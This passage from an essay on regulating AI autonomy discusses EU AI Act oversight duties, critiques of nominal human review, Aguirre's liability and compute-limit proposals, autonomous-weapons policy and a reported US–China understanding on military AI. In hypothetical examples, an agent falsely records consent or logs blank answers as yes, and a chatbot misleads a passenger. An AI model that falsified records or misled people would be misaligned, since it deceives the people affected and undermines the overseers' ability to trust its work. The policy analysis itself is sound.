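The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the problem by classifying systems by use. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps run a power grid. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

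An inspector can apply this rule without deciding whether the software is an agent, because the inspector only needs to know that it screens job applicants. But many agents do work that isn't on the list. Moving customer records to a new database would normally fall outside it, even if the agent falsely recorded that thousands of people had consented. Data-protection law would still apply.

Article 14 also doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A system that acts by itself while a trained person watches, which is level 6 or 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, can comply. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. Otherwise, the article supports supervised autonomy more than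 directed tools.

A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines are large enough to matter, but a company can avoid them by providing proper oversight, so the law penalizes unsupervised systems while still allowing supervised agents.

Foreign companies have to comply if they sell such systems in the EU or if people there use the results. The act doesn't cover a company in Ohio that serves only Americans, and it excludes military systems.

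The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in eight listed areas. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty itself did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the act will take full effect in 2028.

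Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls that talk of simplification and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" accompanied the change. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. Someone who wants stricter rules could instead conclude that governments also compete, since the EU postponed its own penalty when it worried about falling behind.

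### When the overseer becomes an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require the official's contribution to be meaningful. Green finds that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, which fits the later evidence that reviewers miss errors.

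He also argues that the policies can do harm by making a bad system easier to adopt. If critics say an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. The agency doesn't have to fix the algorithm or show that the person can correct it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line official rather than the managers who bought the system.

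In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court accepted the program partly because judges kept their discretion, although it had no evidence that a warned judge could recognise a bad score and disregard it.

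Green wants to put the burden of proof on agencies. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he thinks it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it. He isn't arguing for removing the official, who can hear an explanation that the algorithm cannot consider.

Courts can also treat a decision as automated when a human only nominally made it. European data-protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's recommendation could count as an automated decision if the person reviewing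 it nearly always agrees.

This is a useful precedent for directed tools, but agreement alone is a poor measure of how much a person contributes, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also agree nearly every time. Green's approach suggests a better test. A regulator could require companies to plant known errors among the requests and report how many their approvers catch. A company whose approvers caught one in seven of the planted errors could no longer present them as a safeguard.

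### Liability that rises with autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes liability rules much closer to the penalty in the two-firm game. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, would make whoever builds or runs such a system strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if nobody can prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from either the developer or the company using the system. In some cases executives could face criminal charges.

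A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or is safe and controllable. Aguirre's examples include a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable, a self-driving car that does only one job, and a highly capable general system that is "passive". A powerful tool AI would fall into the last group, so its developer would have a direct financial advantage over a developer of agents.

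Aguirre anticipates Tallinn's master program by requiring that a passive system be very limited in what it can do without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. This closes the loophole, but it greatly weakens the incentive to build directed tools. None of today's leading language models would pass the test, and if a model sold only for answering questions carries the same liability as an agent, its developer has less reason to leave out the loop. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily become autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

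A human who approves an AI agent's actions without really checking them is less of a problem under strict liability, because a court can order the company to pay without deciding whether she checked them. Under ordinary liability, her approval may help the company shift the blame onto her.

Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm. Criminal liability may help to close this gap. But Aguirre concludes that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and treats it mainly as a measure governments can introduce quickly while they prepare regulation.

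Liability could also discourage the use of machines that are safer than people. If a driverless truck has half as many accidents as a human driver, but its owner has to pay for every one, including those nobody could have avoided, a haulier may find it cheaper to keep human drivers. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem for trucks because they do only one job, but it could still discourage the use of a general agent that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace.

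No major jurisdiction has adopted his scheme. The nearest European measure is a 2024 directive that extends strict liability for defective products to software, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, and more autonomous systems aren't automatically held to a higher standard.

### Licences, bans and limits on computing

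A regulator can also require permission in advance, as California does for driverless cars. This is harder with software, because an AI agent may run on a server in another country, and its customers may not know it is an agent.

A legal ban on fully autonomous agents, as Mitchell and colleagues defined them in 2025, would not cover most current agents, because their developers could point to some predefined constraint. Which agents it covered would then depend on how tight a constraint has to be to exempt an agent, and a regulator would have to decide that for each type of system.

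Aguirre would license systems in tiers, with stricter requirements for more capable ones. He would also limit computing power, because it is much easier to measure than autonomy. He proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations for all the computing that goes into a model's output, including its training, and 10²⁰ operations per second when the model runs. Specialised chips could help enforce these limits by reporting their location, blocking connections to unapproved chips, or stopping when a licence runs out.

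A limit on computing avoids the problem of telling tools from agents because it treats them alike. But it would restrict an honest predictor such as Scientist AI as much as an agent of the same size, so it wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to choose the predictor. The limit on running speed could help directed tools indirectly, because a slower machine loses less by waiting for approval.

Aguirre recognises that a company can usually escape a local ban by moving, so he wants the United States, China and others to agree on the limits. He thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the necessary chips. This makes chips easier to regulate than software, which anyone can copy. But as chips get faster, smaller groups of them will reach the limit, and better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less computing. Regulators would have to inspect more sites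 and keep lowering the limit.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The United States has had an official policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Pentagon's directive, which it revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though people sometimes describe it that way. American officials have explained that human judgment need not mean manual control, and that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

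The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon that only steers itself to a target a person has chosen is semi-autonomous. A drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its pilot would normally be semi-autonomous. This line is clearer than those in most rules for software because it depends on a particular decision, the choice of target. A software update could still move the same drone across the line by letting it search for vehicles by itself. The directive calls for new testing after such changes.

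Under Pentagon policy, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The policy therefore lets weapons skip review when competition is fiercest. It binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

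### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two most important rivals. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

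The first promise covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Bessent later used the narrower version again, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A human is still involved when a general orders an offensive in which thousands of drones choose their own targets, or when an officer approves a list of targets that she has no time to read.

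China's official account is less specific and doesn't mention a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

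The two-firm game gives a reason to doubt Bessent's statement that the rivalry over AI would not affect this understanding. If an autonomous weapon reacts faster than a supervised one, each country gains by deploying it whatever the other does, and a spoken promise doesn't change that incentive. Compliance would also be harder to verify than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count and whose silos satellites can photograph, because a photograph can't show whether a drone waits for a person's command.

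The two countries have at least begun to talk regularly. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. It could also help them build a record of honest reporting, which each would need before relying on the other's restraint.

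A narrower promise may be easier to keep. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gains much by giving that decision to a machine, so they gave up very little by agreeing. The agreement is therefore a weak precedent for drones, where autonomy already brings a large advantage.

### Would people insist on a responsible human anyway?

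New rules may be unnecessary, because customers, courts and insurers want a person to answer for important decisions. Software can't answer for a decision in court, and a patient wants a doctor to explain a bad outcome. If customers refuse to buy from a firm that leaves such decisions to a machine, deploying agents gives no advantage, and the two firms in the game keep their tools for commercial reasons.

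Existing law supports this demand. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Doctors, auditors and structural engineers are personally responsible for work they sign, whatever software they used. Medical device rules and professional licensing have also helped to keep surgeons in charge of their robots.

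This is a good argument for professions in which a named person can lose her licence. It is weaker elsewhere, because people can hold a company to account even when no human controlled the decision. Air Canada owed the passenger only about 800 Canadian dollars, and an airline could pay many such claims for less than it would cost to have staff check every answer. Passengers also ride in driverless taxis, apparently content that a company will pay if something goes wrong.

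The demand for accountability can produce the nominal human that Green warns about. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system she barely controls, and this protects the company that designed it. An employer who needs somebody to blame has no particular reason to give her the time, information or authority to prevent mistakes.

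Responsibility also doesn't guarantee attention. The New York lawyers signed their brief knowing they would have to answer for it, but they didn't check whether the cases it cited existed. Their opponents found the error because they had to look up the cases to reply. Many people harmed by an agent's mistake have no such reason to investigate. Most customers who never agreed to receive advertising will delete it without learning that an agent recorded their blank answers as yes.
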